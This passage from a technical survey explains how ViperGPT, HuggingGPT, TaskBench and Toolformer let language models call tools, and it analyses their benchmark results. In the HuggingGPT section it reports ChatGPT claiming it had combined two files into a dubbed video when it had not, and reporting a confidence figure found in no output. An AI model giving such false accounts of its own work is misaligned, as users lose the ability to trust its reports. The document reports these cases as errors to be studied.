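The same problem is more obvious on OK-VQA, because ViperGPT can query GPT-3 for facts and BLIP-2 on its own cannot. One question shows a toy and asks what the real animal does in the winter. BLIP-2 answers "ski". ViperGPT's program uses BLIP-2 to identify the toy as a bear, then queries GPT-3 about what bears do in winter and gets "hibernate". Surís and colleagues emphasise ViperGPT's 6-point lead over BLIP-2, the best earlier model built from publicly available resources, but its lead over Flamingo is only 1.3 points. In the prompt's OK-VQA example, the program also sends the complete question to BLIP-2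 and passes that answer to the final step along with GPT-3's. Programs in this style therefore don't rely only on splitting up the question.

The NExT-QA result is the most surprising, since ViperGPT had no video model. ViperGPT came within about three points of the best trained system overall and beat it on the hard questions, a subset meant to require more than a single frame. Its lead was small on questions about time and large on questions about causes. Some of the lead may come from GPT-3's knowledge of how people usually behave, which helps it choose a plausible answer from the list. The paper does not report how often GPT-3 would choose correctly without information from the video.

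All of these results are from 2023, and the baselines are models of that time. The results soon became hard to reproduce exactly, because OpenAI was due to end access to Codex on March 23, the same month the paper came out. Surís and colleagues added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to their code as replacements, but said they had not tested them extensively.

### Switching off one function at a time

Surís and colleagues also wanted to know how much each function contributes. Checking each function's outputs was impractical because the datasets lack correct answers for the intermediate steps. Comparing programs that use a function with programs that don't would be misleading, because one group may be answering harder questions.

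The ViperGPT paper measures how much each function contributes by disabling one at a time, leaving the programs unchanged. The disabled function returns a default value that carries no information. For instance, `find` could always return the whole picture. The paper then reruns the programs that use the function and measures how far the score falls.

In the program for "pizza front", for example, if `compute_depth` gave every pizza the same depth, sorting would leave the pizzas in GLIP's original order, and the program would return the first one. Any resulting drop in the score would measure how much the depth estimates had contributed.

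On RefCOCO, Surís and colleagues did this for the vision functions and for Python's sorting, comparisons and arithmetic, and found that the two groups were about equally important. This is good evidence that the logic in the programs contributes to their results. It is weaker evidence that writing a program was the right approach, because a program built around a sorting step will usually fail without it, even if a simpler method would have found the same object.

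### How far the program explains the answer

Surís and colleagues claim that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", unlike earlier systems, whose jointly trained modules did not always do their intended jobs. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) argued that in such cases the program no longer explains the system's behaviour, since a reader cannot use it to predict the intermediate results. The paper proposed testing whether each module's output is correct for its intended job.

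The claim holds for the steps between modules. The muffin program returned "4" because Python divided the number of items in the muffin list, eight, by the number in the other list, two. The answer depended only on those two counts, so if GLIP had found six muffins, the program would have returned "3".

The claim does not cover what happens inside the modules, which are as opaque here as in VisProg's visual rationales. Using pretrained models prevents their roles from drifting during joint training, but it does not ensure the correct outputs that the 2020 test requires. When Wan and colleagues checked samples of VisProg's work by hand, they traced most errors to the vision models and very few to the programs.

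A function's name can also suggest abilities that the model behind it lacks. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* gives the example of a detector that can find a "white mug" but struggles with a "microwaveable mug". Both calls look equally reasonable in the code, and Codex has no information indicating that the second is likely to fail.

A program explains less of its answer when it leaves more of the work to a single module. In one of the paper's video examples, the question is what a boy did after he dropped some sparkles on the floor. The program finds the moment of the drop at frame 25, moves to frame 26 and uses BLIP-2 to describe the boy. BLIP-2 returns "a child running with fire in his hands". GPT-3 receives this description with the possible answers and selects "pick it up". The description does not mention picking anything up, so the decisive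 step is GPT-3's choice, which the program does not explain. The program explains even less when a detection fails and it passes the whole question to BLIP-2.

A program shows how an answer was reached, but the method can be wrong even when the answer is right. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, found that when programs of this kind gave the right answer, the program was wrong 33% of the time. This can easily happen with yes-or-no questions, because a program that checks the wrong thing still has a good chance of returning the right answer. A reader who knows Python can find the mistake in the code.

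### What has become of the approach

Later researchers still had models write Python but criticised the fixed list of functions. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (2025) argues that a list written by people in advance limits ViperGPT and VisProg to what those people thought of. The paper's system, VADAR, can add functions to the list.

In *PyVision*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the vision functions. A model that can process images receives the picture, the question and access to Python with its standard image-processing libraries. It writes code, receives the output, including any new pictures, and then writes more code or answers. In one example, it has to count nested squares. Its first program detects ten outlines. The model works out that each square has an inner and an outer edge, which makes five squares, and then prints the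 length of each outline to check.

PyVision raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 48.1% to 79.2% on simple visual puzzles like this one. It also raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.8 points on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. More than 83% of the tools PyVision wrote for V* were for cropping. In ViperGPT's notation, PyVision gives the program generator π the image x as well as the query q, and runs π again after each result.

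*SpatialClaw* is closer to ViperGPT. It keeps a set of ready-made functions for perception and geometry, but the model writes one block of code at a time, using the outputs of earlier blocks. These models now commonly have a general code interpreter as well. *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, gives one to models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro so that they can crop, measure and compare parts of an image.

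Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, object to Python because it hides the layout of a picture behind variables and loops. They fine-tuned models to draw helper lines on geometry problems in SVG, a text format for graphics that states each shape's coordinates. One 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 19.5% to 30.9%, compared with 21.8% after fine-tuning on written reasoning without drawings.

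The muffin question depends mainly on counting, which is now easy when there are few objects. *VTOS* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) left pictures with fewer than ten objects out of its counting test because detectors already do well on them. Crowded pictures are still hard. On pictures with 10 to 100 objects, a detector with a fixed threshold was off by 53 objects on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked directly, was off by 35.

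Ge and colleagues reduced the error to 23 by having Sonnet write many candidate programs, test them on sample pictures, study the failures and try again. A hand-designed program using the same tools, with thresholds tuned on sample pictures, had an error of 47, so most of the improvement came from the search. The search takes about 45 calls to the language model. The finished program works on new pictures without any further calls, whereas ViperGPT writes a new program for every question.

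ViperGPT's programs are trustworthy as explanations partly because they compute the answer from the intermediate values. In step-by-step systems such as PyVision, the model receives the intermediate results and then writes the answer itself, so the answer need not depend on them.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the intermediate results were relevant in two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which crop and enlarge parts of a picture before answering. For each correct answer on V*, GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops contained the object in question. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's passed this lenient test. Similarly, a large share of the code written by *PyVision-RL* (2026), a trained version of PyVision, just displays the original picture again. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey, says the main bottleneck for this kind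 of work is getting the code to produce evidence that supports the answer.

Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards a correct answer, or simply using a tool, without checking what the tool returned. They trained a model, CodeV, with an additional reward for crops that contain useful evidence, and its share of relevant crops rose without a loss of accuracy. A model can still produce a relevant crop without using it, so *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) also requires the model's next reasoning step to match what the crop shows.

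## How HuggingGPT plans subtasks for other models

HuggingGPT has ChatGPT write its plan as a list of subtasks, whereas VisProg and ViperGPT write theirs as a program. Ordinary software then runs a separate model for each subtask. Shen and colleagues' system supports 24 types of subtask, including translation, object detection, speech recognition and video generation, so it can handle sound and video as well as text and pictures.

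A request goes through four stages:

1. In task planning, ChatGPT breaks the request into subtasks and records which ones depend on others.
2. In model selection, ChatGPT picks a model for each subtask from a short list of popular ones on Hugging Face.
3. In task execution, the software runs the chosen models and collects their outputs.
4. In response generation, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes an answer for the user.

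### The planning record

The planning prompt contains instructions, the list of task types, some in-context examples and the earlier conversation. Including the conversation lets a user refer to something like "the above image". Under the instructions, ChatGPT should return an empty result if it cannot turn the request into subtasks.

For each subtask, ChatGPT fills in a JSON record with four fields.

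| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `task` | The type of subtask, chosen from the list |
| `id` | A number that identifies the subtask |
| `dep` | The numbers of the subtasks that have to finish first, or -1 if there are none |
| `args` | The inputs: text, or the location of a picture, sound or video file |

Some subtasks need inputs that do not exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan. VisProg handles this with variables such as `BOX0`. HuggingGPT's plan is in JSON, which has no variables, so it uses placeholders such as `<resource>-0`, which stands for the output of subtask 0.

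One of the in-context examples is a plan for making a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in an existing picture. Slightly adapted, it looks like this:

```
[{"task": "pose-detection", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"image": "person.jpg"}},
 {"task": "pose-text-to-image", "id": 1, "dep": [0],
  "args": {"image": "<resource>-0", "text": "a girl reading a book"}}]
```

Subtask 0 detects the person's pose and can start immediately. Subtask 1 generates the new picture from the pose and the text, and its `dep` field makes it wait for subtask 0. When the pose is ready, the software replaces `<resource>-0` with the pose and runs subtask 1.

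The software can read the plan only if the JSON is valid. To make this more likely, Shen and colleagues set ChatGPT to favour the most probable next word at every step, and slightly raised the scores of formatting characters such as curly brackets.

Later systems use similar records. In *OrchDAG* (2025), each record has a task number, a tool name, the tool's inputs and a list of dependencies. A reference such as `$2.outputkey1` picks out one named part of an earlier result, which is useful when a tool returns several outputs and the next tool needs only one.

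### Running the subtasks

Shen and colleagues also show a longer version of the pose request, in which the user wants a spoken description of the new picture as well. ChatGPT plans six subtasks. Their order follows from the inputs that each one needs:

```
detect pose → generate picture → write caption → convert to speech
                      ├→ detect objects
                      └→ classify picture
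```

This is a directed acyclic graph, a set of items joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The software can start a subtask once every subtask that points to it has finished. The pose has to come before the new picture. Three models can then process the new picture at the same time. The speech model can start once the caption is ready, even if the object detector and the classifier are still running. If every subtask took a minute, the plan would take four minutes instead of six.

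In another of the paper's examples, a pose detector and a captioning model run first, in parallel. The image generator runs after both finish because it uses the pose and the caption.

This kind of plan cannot include a loop. If a user wanted HuggingGPT to redraw a picture until its caption mentioned a book, the drawing subtask would depend on a caption of its own output. A ViperGPT program could repeat the drawing and captioning with a Python loop.

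The models can run on the user's computers or on Hugging Face's servers. HuggingGPT tries the local copies first because they are faster, and uses the servers for models it does not have locally.

### Writing the answer

The models return structured data, such as boxes with labels and probabilities, or a ranked list of answers. ChatGPT turns this into a reply and sometimes does part of the task itself. In one example, the user asks how many objects are in a photo of an airport. The detector returns boxes for two buses, two planes, two trucks and two people, but no subtask counts them, and ChatGPT answers that there are eight objects.

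ChatGPT also has to reconcile conflicting outputs from different models. In one example, a user asks what the animal in a photo is and what it is doing. The classifier gives "tiger" a probability of 0.89, but the captioning model describes a zebra. A question-answering model ranks "sitting" first, at 0.83, and "laying down" second, at 0.74. ChatGPT answers that a tiger is lying down. It sensibly ignores the zebra, but it also ignores the higher-ranked "sitting". It then reports 77.8% confidence in "laying down", a number that does not appear in any of the outputs.

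A more serious error occurs when a user asks for a video of an astronaut with dubbed speech. The plan has one subtask to generate the video and another to generate the speech, but none to join them. The models return two separate files, yet ChatGPT writes that it combined them into a dubbed video.

Like VisProg, HuggingGPT records the output of each step. But a language model then writes HuggingGPT's explanation and can invent a step, which could not happen in VisProg's visual rationale. A user who wants to know what HuggingGPT did has to check the plan and the recorded outputs.

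### The muffin question as a subtask

A HuggingGPT plan for the muffin question could have just one subtask. This is a constructed example, not output from ChatGPT.

```
[{"task": "object-detection", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"image": "muffins.jpg"}}]
```

In HuggingGPT, object detection takes only an image as input, so the plan cannot specify muffins. The detector returns every object it recognises, ideally as eight boxes labelled "muffin" and two labelled "child". ChatGPT would then have to count the boxes and divide eight by two while writing its answer, since the 24 task types do not include a calculator.

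The plan could instead use a vision-language model to count the muffins and then the children, but ChatGPT would still do the division.

HuggingGPT could also go wrong in the airport example because the detector has no labels for muffins or children. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs whose 80 categories include cake, donut and person, so it might return eight cakes and two people. ChatGPT interprets the results after they arrive, so it could probably work out from the question that the cakes are muffins. But if the detector missed the muffins, ChatGPT could not try another model, because it would already have finished planning.

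### How often the plans were right

To test the planning stage, Shen and colleagues had annotators submit 3,497 requests and used GPT-4 to write a reference plan for each. According to these plans, 1,450 requests needed a single subtask, 1,917 needed a sequence of subtasks and 130 needed a graph of them. The plans averaged 1.82 subtasks.

Shen and colleagues then compared the plans of three other models with the references, checking only the types of subtask, not the arguments. For sequences, they also measured edit distance, which is based on how many subtasks one would have to add, remove or replace to turn a plan into the reference plan. It is 0 for a perfect match. A graph request can have several good plans, so they also had GPT-4 judge whether each graph plan was correct.

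| Controller | Single: accuracy | Sequence: F1 | Sequence: edit distance | Graph: F1 | Graph: approved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 6.48% | 22.80% | 0.83 | 20.59% | 13.14% |
| Vicuna-7b | 23.86% | 22.89% | 0.80 | 18.66% | 19.17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.62% | 51.92% | 0.54 | 51.91% | 50.48% |

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, planned subtasks far better than the two small open models, but it chose the same type of subtask as GPT-4 for only about half of the single-task requests.

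These scores measure agreement with GPT-4's plans, so they are reliable only to the extent that those plans are correct. Shen and colleagues also tested the models against plans that experts wrote for 46 complex requests, 24 of them sequential and 22 with graphs. GPT-4 got 41.36% of the sequential plans and 58.33% of the graph plans right, while GPT-3.5 got 18.18% and 20.83%.

GPT-4's labels are probably better on the larger set, where most requests are simpler, but they also seem inconsistent. In a separate test of different in-context examples, GPT-4's accuracy on single-task requests was at most 67.52%. Only the GPT-4-labelled set contains single-task requests, so GPT-4 apparently failed to reproduce about a third of its own labels. Some of GPT-3.5's "mistakes" may therefore be reasonable plans that differ from the reference.

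The expert test used so few requests that one plan changes a score by more than four percentage points. The reported scores also don't fit the stated numbers of requests. A score of 58.33% would be 14 out of 24, but the paper lists 22 graph requests, and 41.36% is not a whole number of requests out of either 22 or 24. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 planned better than GPT-3.5, but not of how often GPT-4 would succeed in general.

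In the test of in-context examples, variety also helped the weaker controller more. When the examples covered ten types of subtask instead of two, GPT-3.5's accuracy on single-task requests rose from 43.31% to 52.83%, while GPT-4's rose only from 65.59% to 67.52%. Using more than four examples made little further difference.

The planning scores are too high because they don't take the arguments into account. In one demonstration in the paper, a user asks for an outline drawing of a photo, then asks for a new picture based on the outlines. The second plan contains the correct type of subtask, but its image argument is the original photo instead of the outline drawing. The automatic scoring would count this plan as correct.

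### Following 130 requests to the end

Shen and colleagues also had three experts judge how HuggingGPT handled 130 requests, from planning to final answer. To write each request, they picked three to five types of subtask and made up something a user might ask for.

| Measure | Alpaca-13b | Vicuna-13b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that could run | 51.04% | 79.41% | 91.22% |
| Rational plans | 32.17% | 58.41% | 78.47% |
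| Model choices that could run | n/a | n/a | 93.89% |
| Rational model choices | n/a | n/a | 84.29% |
| Requests resolved | 6.92% | 15.64% | 63.08% |

A plan counted as rational if it was a sensible way to do what the user asked. The second row of scores is lower than the first because some plans could run but weren't sensible.

With GPT-3.5, 78.47% of the plans and 84.29% of the model choices were rational. Multiplying the two gives about 66%, close to the 63.08% of requests that HuggingGPT resolved. If the multiplication is valid, planning and model selection account for most of the failures, and running the models and writing the answer account for only about three percentage points.

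The multiplication assumes that a good model choice is equally likely after a good plan and after a bad one, but hard requests may cause both kinds of error. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, both stages would be rational for 78.47% of requests, and the later stages would have to account for a loss of about 15 points. If the errors never overlapped, both stages would be rational for 62.76% of requests, slightly less than the share resolved. The calculation also assumes that HuggingGPT never resolves a request after a poor plan or model choice.

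The later stages clearly matter with a weaker controller. Vicuna-13b produced rational plans for 58.41% of requests but resolved only 15.64%.

### TaskBench

Eight months after HuggingGPT, the same group published a larger benchmark that also scores the arguments. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, avoided having GPT-4 solve each request by creating the plan before the request:

1. They built a graph of tools, with a link wherever one tool could follow another. For most of the tools, this meant that the output of one had to be a suitable input for the next.
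2. They sampled a small part of the graph: a single tool, a chain or a branching plan.
3. GPT-4 wrote a request that would need those tools, then filled in their arguments.
4. Automatic checks removed examples whose plans no longer matched the sampled tools, and people reviewed the requests.

This produced 17,331 examples in three collections: 23 types of Hugging Face task, 40 multimedia tools such as video editors, and 40 everyday services such as shopping and navigation. The plans are still imperfect, as three experts who rated 50 examples gave the match between request and plan an average of 3.66 out of 5.

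The table below shows F1 scores for choosing the tools, linking them, naming their arguments, and getting both the names and the values right.

| Collection | Model | Tools | Links | Argument names | Names and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 81.54% | 54.70% | 77.31% | 60.86% |
| Hugging Face | GPT-3.5 | 69.49% | 33.36% | 55.88% | 36.32% |
| Multimedia | GPT-4 | 90.90% | 69.27% | 87.06% | 72.31% |
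| Multimedia | GPT-3.5 | 72.83% | 44.02% | 65.91% | 40.80% |
| Everyday services | GPT-4 | 96.91% | 80.53% | 97.02% | 71.14% |
| Everyday services | GPT-3.5 | 85.37% | 60.67% | 81.97% | 55.66% |

Both models were much better at choosing tools than at linking them. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because one wrong tool makes all of its links wrong too. The argument scores show how much the earlier test missed. On the Hugging Face tasks, GPT-4 scored 81.54% for tools but only 60.86% for arguments with their values.

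TaskBench does not run the plans. Its requests refer to nonexistent files such as "example.png", as Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *m&m's*, a benchmark with working tools.

In *ToolLIFT*, You, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from each of TaskBench's Hugging Face and multimedia collections. On new Hugging Face requests, it scored 98.71% for choosing tools and 87.90% for the links between them. Its complete plans, including the arguments, were right 77.44% of the time.

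Those scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's from 2023. GPT-4 had no training on TaskBench, and You and colleagues removed requests whose arguments no model could have inferred and kept fewer of the single-tool requests. The everyday services collection is a better test of general planning because its tools were not in the training data. On that collection, the model scored 98.06% for tools, but only 69.30% of its complete plans were right.

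You and colleagues paid special attention to where each argument comes from. Their plans use a marker for the output of an earlier tool, much like HuggingGPT's placeholder, and the training rewards the model for pointing to the right tool. On the everyday services, the model chose the wrong source for 5.54% of arguments, compared with 10.15% when training used a simpler reward. In one remaining mistake, the request was to email meeting notes to Alice, with her phone number given as a backup. The model planned the steps in the right order and passed on the right notes, but sent them by text message.

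In two other 2026 studies, linking the tools is still the harder part. Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *DiG-Plan* that a model writing a plan from left to right commits too early to its first tools. In their system, a diffusion language model, which repeatedly revises a whole draft, proposes the tools, and an ordinary language model then links them. On 501 TaskBench requests, this raised the F1 score for tools from 0.63 to 0.73, but the system found only about 27% of the reference links. They note that a request may have several valid plans but TaskBench accepts only one, so some of the missing links may not be errors.

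In *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) added requests with loops, such as checking a result and correcting it, and more requests in which separate branches join. HuggingGPT's format can express the joins but not the loops. They trained an extra network that summarizes the relevant part of the tool graph for the language model. With Vicuna-7B on the multimedia tools, this raised the score for tools from 34.78% to 86.80%, and the share of fully correct plans from 2.05% to 54.76%. Vicuna is an old and weak model, however, and the network may help a stronger planner less.

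### Delay, prompt length and instability

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that HuggingGPT depends heavily on its language model and cannot guarantee that its plans will be workable or optimal. They also name three practical problems.

HuggingGPT is slow because it calls the language model several times for each request. The six-subtask pose example could take eight calls: one to write the plan, six to choose the models and one to write the answer. VisProg and ViperGPT need only one call to write a program, although some of their programs then call a language model as a tool.

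Prompt length limits how many models HuggingGPT can choose from, because ChatGPT needs a description of each candidate. In 2023, Shen and colleagues considered even 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) too few to connect large numbers of models. This limit has since eased; DeepSeek-V4, for example, accepts about a million tokens.

The third problem is instability. ChatGPT may ignore the required format or give a wrong answer, and either error can stop the rest of the process. In the human evaluation, almost 9% of GPT-3.5's plans could not run.

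The format also affects benchmark scores. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) reran TaskBench for *ToLeaP*, a study of 41 language models, and found that the benchmark's complex JSON often caused parsing errors and lowered scores. They also traced at least 10% of the failures they examined across several benchmarks to mistakes in the benchmarks. A model can therefore choose the right tools and still score low on TaskBench because of a misplaced bracket or a bad reference plan.

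## How Toolformer trains a model to insert its own calls

Unlike the other three systems, Toolformer changes the language model itself. Schick and colleagues took GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it insert tool calls into ordinary web text. They kept only the calls whose results made the next few words easier for GPT-J to predict, then fine-tuned it on the resulting text.

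Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer without having people label the calls as good or bad, because such labels are expensive and because the calls that people consider useful may not be the ones that help a model.

### Writing candidate calls

A Toolformer call is text in square brackets, such as `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]`. It contains the tool's name, the input, an arrow and the result. GPT-J could already produce brackets and arrows, so its vocabulary did not have to change.

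For each of the five tools, Schick and colleagues wrote a prompt with a short instruction and a few in-context examples. One example for the question-answering tool takes the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania" and adds the call `[QA("Where was Joe Biden born?")]` before "Scranton". The prompt ends with a new passage from CCNet, a large collection of web text. The software then produces candidate calls in three steps:

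1. At every position i in the passage, it computes pᵢ, the probability that GPT-J would open a call there. It keeps the positions where pᵢ is above a threshold, τₛ, normally 5%. If there are more than five, it keeps the five most probable.
2. At each of these positions, GPT-J writes up to five different calls.
3. The software runs all the calls and records the results.

Calculator and translation calls were rare, so for these tools Toolformer dropped the 5% minimum and tried ten calls at each of up to 20 positions.

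The prompt contains the whole passage, so GPT-J can use the words after a call when writing it. This helps GPT-J write a relevant query, but the query can also contain the answer it is meant to retrieve.

### The filter

The filter uses a loss, a number that is high when GPT-J predicts the passage badly. For a call at position i, the loss is:

L(z) = −Σₜ wₜ · log p(xᵢ₊ₜ | z, x₁ … xᵢ₊ₜ₋₁), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

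The x's are the tokens of the passage, z is any text the software puts in front of it, and p is the probability that GPT-J gives to the correct next token. A token adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, and it adds more as the probability falls.

The weights wₜ make the tokens closest to the call count more. They start at 1 and fall by 0.2 per token until they reach zero. Dividing them by their sum gives 0.333, 0.267, 0.200, 0.133 and 0.067 for the first five tokens and zero for the rest. A result therefore has to help almost immediately, which favours calls placed just before the information is needed.

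The software computes the loss with three different texts in front of the passage and combines them into two numbers:

L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = the lower of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)

Toolformer keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f, where τ_f is a second threshold, normally 1.0. During this test, it puts the call before the passage, although the call will later go in the middle. It does this because GPT-J had not yet seen such calls in training, and an unfamiliar bracket in mid-sentence would have made its predictions worse.

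L⁻ is the lower of two losses because either comparison alone would keep some useless calls. Suppose GPT-J writes the question "Is Coca-Cola also called Coke?" just before the word "Coke". The question makes "Coke" easy to predict whatever the tool returns, so the call would seem very helpful compared with no call. But the loss is already low for the call without its result, so adding the result can lower it only slightly.

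A call without a result may instead be a confusing start to a passage and make the prediction worse. A result that only cleared up this confusion would look helpful compared with the bare call, even though GPT-J would have predicted the text just as well with no call. Toolformer therefore keeps a call only if including its result improves the prediction compared with both the bare call and no call.

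### A worked example

In the sentence "The bakery packed 1,316 muffins into 28 boxes, so each box holds 47 muffins", GPT-J might propose the call `Calculator(1316 / 28)` just before "47". This example assumes that the result changes only the probability of "47", and it uses made-up probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Text in front of the passage | Probability of "47" | What "47" adds to the loss |
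|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.333 × 3.91 = 1.30 |
| The call without its result | 0.02 | 0.333 × 3.91 = 1.30 |
| The call with its result | 0.90 | 0.333 × 0.11 = 0.04 |

The other tokens add the same amount in all three cases and cancel out. The loss falls by about 1.27, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0 but not one of 2.0. If "47" had come two tokens later, its weight would have been 0.200, the loss would have fallen by 0.76, and the call would have failed at 1.0 as well.

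To pass a threshold of 1.0, a result that helps with only the first token must make that token about 20 times more likely, so GPT-J must initially have given it a probability below 5%. The muffin question is probably too easy to meet this requirement. If GPT-J already gives "4" a probability of 0.5 and the calculator raises it to 0.9, the loss falls by only 0.2, so the filter would discard the call even though it is correct.

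### What the filter got wrong

Schick and colleagues published some real calls with their scores (L⁻ − L⁺) and their own judgement of whether each was useful.

| Passage | Call and result | Score | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the Nile, just before "6,853 kilometers" | Question answering: 6,853 km | 2.08 | Yes |
| An advertisement: "Catch this fast train to success!" | Wikipedia search for "Fast train success": text about a hit single by the band April Wine | 0.92 | No |
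| A caption for pictures of an Easter egg hunt | Calendar: Friday, April 19, 2013 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Hospital statistics, just before "65%" | Calculator, 85 / 23: 3.70 | −0.02 | No |

The "Fast train success" search is a false positive. It returns text about a rock band, which is irrelevant to the advertisement but still lowers GPT-J's loss. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the usual threshold for Wikipedia searches was 1.0, which would have filtered it out. The Easter call is a false negative, because the date is relevant but the score is too low.

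Schick and colleagues suggest that a few useless calls in the training text may help, because they make the model less likely to rely blindly on every result. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on cleaner calls.

### The training text

| Tool | What does the work | Threshold τ_f | Surviving examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | A keyword search that returns short extracts | 1.0 | 60,974 |
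| Calendar | Software that returns the current date | 1.0 | 20,587 |
| Question answering | Atlas, a language model that retrieves documents before it answers | 1.0 | 18,526 |
| Calculator | A Python script for the four basic operations | 0.5 | 3,680 |
| Translation into English | NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages | 0.5 | 3,156 |

The calculator produced few examples even though Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents for it. They searched mainly where arithmetic was likely, such as passages with three numbers close together, one of which could be calculated from the other two. At the usual threshold of 1.0, only 994 examples would have been kept.

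For calendar calls, the right "current date" for an old web page is the day it appeared. The software took that date from the page's web address and skipped the pages whose address had none, about 82% of them. It also removed translation calls for phrases that appeared only later in the passage. GPT-J could write those calls only because the prompt showed it the whole passage, and it would not have the later text when writing something new.

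The software then inserted the surviving calls and their results at their positions in the passages, and Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on up to 25,000 examples per tool. Apart from the calls, this was the same kind of text that language models normally learn from, so GPT-J should not have lost its other abilities. They checked this with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). On Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 9.9 to 10.3, but it rose by the same amount when they fine-tuned GPT-J on the passages without calls, so the calls themselves caused no measurable increase.

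### Pausing for a result

The trained model generates text as usual until it writes an arrow. The harness then pauses generation, runs the call, inserts the result and the closing bracket, and lets the model continue.

In a constructed example for the muffin question, the prompt is "There are eight muffins and two children. How many can each child have? The answer is". The model writes `[Calculator(8 / 2) →` and stops. The harness adds `4]`, and the model continues with "4".

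### Results with calls on and off

Schick and colleagues switched off the calls in the finished model by setting the probability of opening a call to zero. This separates the benefit of the tools from that of the extra training. All the models received instructions but no in-context examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on | GPT-3 |
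|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (complete a statement with a fact) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (math word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (math word problems) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| MLQA, questions in Spanish | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, questions in German | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
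| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer's gains are largest on math. Its ASDiv score was 32.9 points higher than the original GPT-J's, and turning off the calls removed 25.6 of those points. The other 7.3 came from training on text full of worked sums, which apparently improved GPT-J's own arithmetic.

On T-REx, the model used the question-answering tool for 98.1% of the statements and beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. However, GPT-3 didn't have this tool, which is a language model with access to documents. Schick and colleagues also used a larger version of it in testing than in training. The result shows that GPT-J learned to query a good source, but it doesn't show that GPT-J has as much knowledge as GPT-3.

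Toolformer was tested on WebQuestions and TriviaQA without its question-answering tool, which would have made those tests trivial. With only Wikipedia search available, it scored lower than GPT-3. The search engine often returned extracts that did not fit the question, and the model could not reword its query and try again.

The multilingual test gives the model a paragraph in English and a question about it in another language. Calling the translation tool improved the score in all six languages, but by at most 1.8 points. In German, Chinese and Arabic, Toolformer still did worse than the original GPT-J, because the additional training on mostly English text lowered its score by more than translation raised it. Translation could in principle have helped much more, since the original GPT-J scored between 23% and 27% when the questions were already in English.

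On Dateset, the whole improvement comes from the calendar, but the model called it for only 54.8% of the questions. Even with today's date, the model has to count backwards or forwards on its own, which may be why it got only about a quarter of the answers right.

The method works only if the model is large enough. Schick and colleagues repeated the training with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. The models with 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them, though Wikipedia search helped somewhat. The tools began to help at about 775 million parameters.

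That threshold applies to the models and training methods of the time. *Tool-R0* used a different kind of training to raise the average score of a newer model with only half a billion parameters from 15.47% to 30.57% on five tests of tool calling. Those tests measure whether the model writes the right call, not whether it uses the result well.

### How easily the model starts a call

The scores above depend on a change to how the model generates text. Schick and colleagues had it open a call whenever an opening bracket was among the ten most probable next tokens, rather than only when the bracket was the most probable.

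| When the model opens a call | T-REx: share with a call | T-REx: correct | WebQuestions: share with a call | WebQuestions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% |
| If the bracket is the most probable token | 40.3% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| If it is among the top 3 | 82.8% | 52.9% | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| If it is among the top 10 | 98.1% | 53.5% | 100% | 26.3% |

Under the normal rule, the model tended to skip calls it didn't need. It got 44.3% of the T-REx statements right when it made no call, compared with 34.9% of all statements when calls were disabled. Under the top-10 rule, it called a tool almost every time and lost this selectivity.

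The rule makes sense for these tests, which Schick and colleagues chose because at least one of the tools should help. But the rule weakens their claim that the model learned for itself when to call a tool. The best scores are good evidence that the model picks a suitable tool and writes a useful input, but they provide little evidence about whether it would avoid calling tools in an ordinary conversation.

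### What the method could not teach

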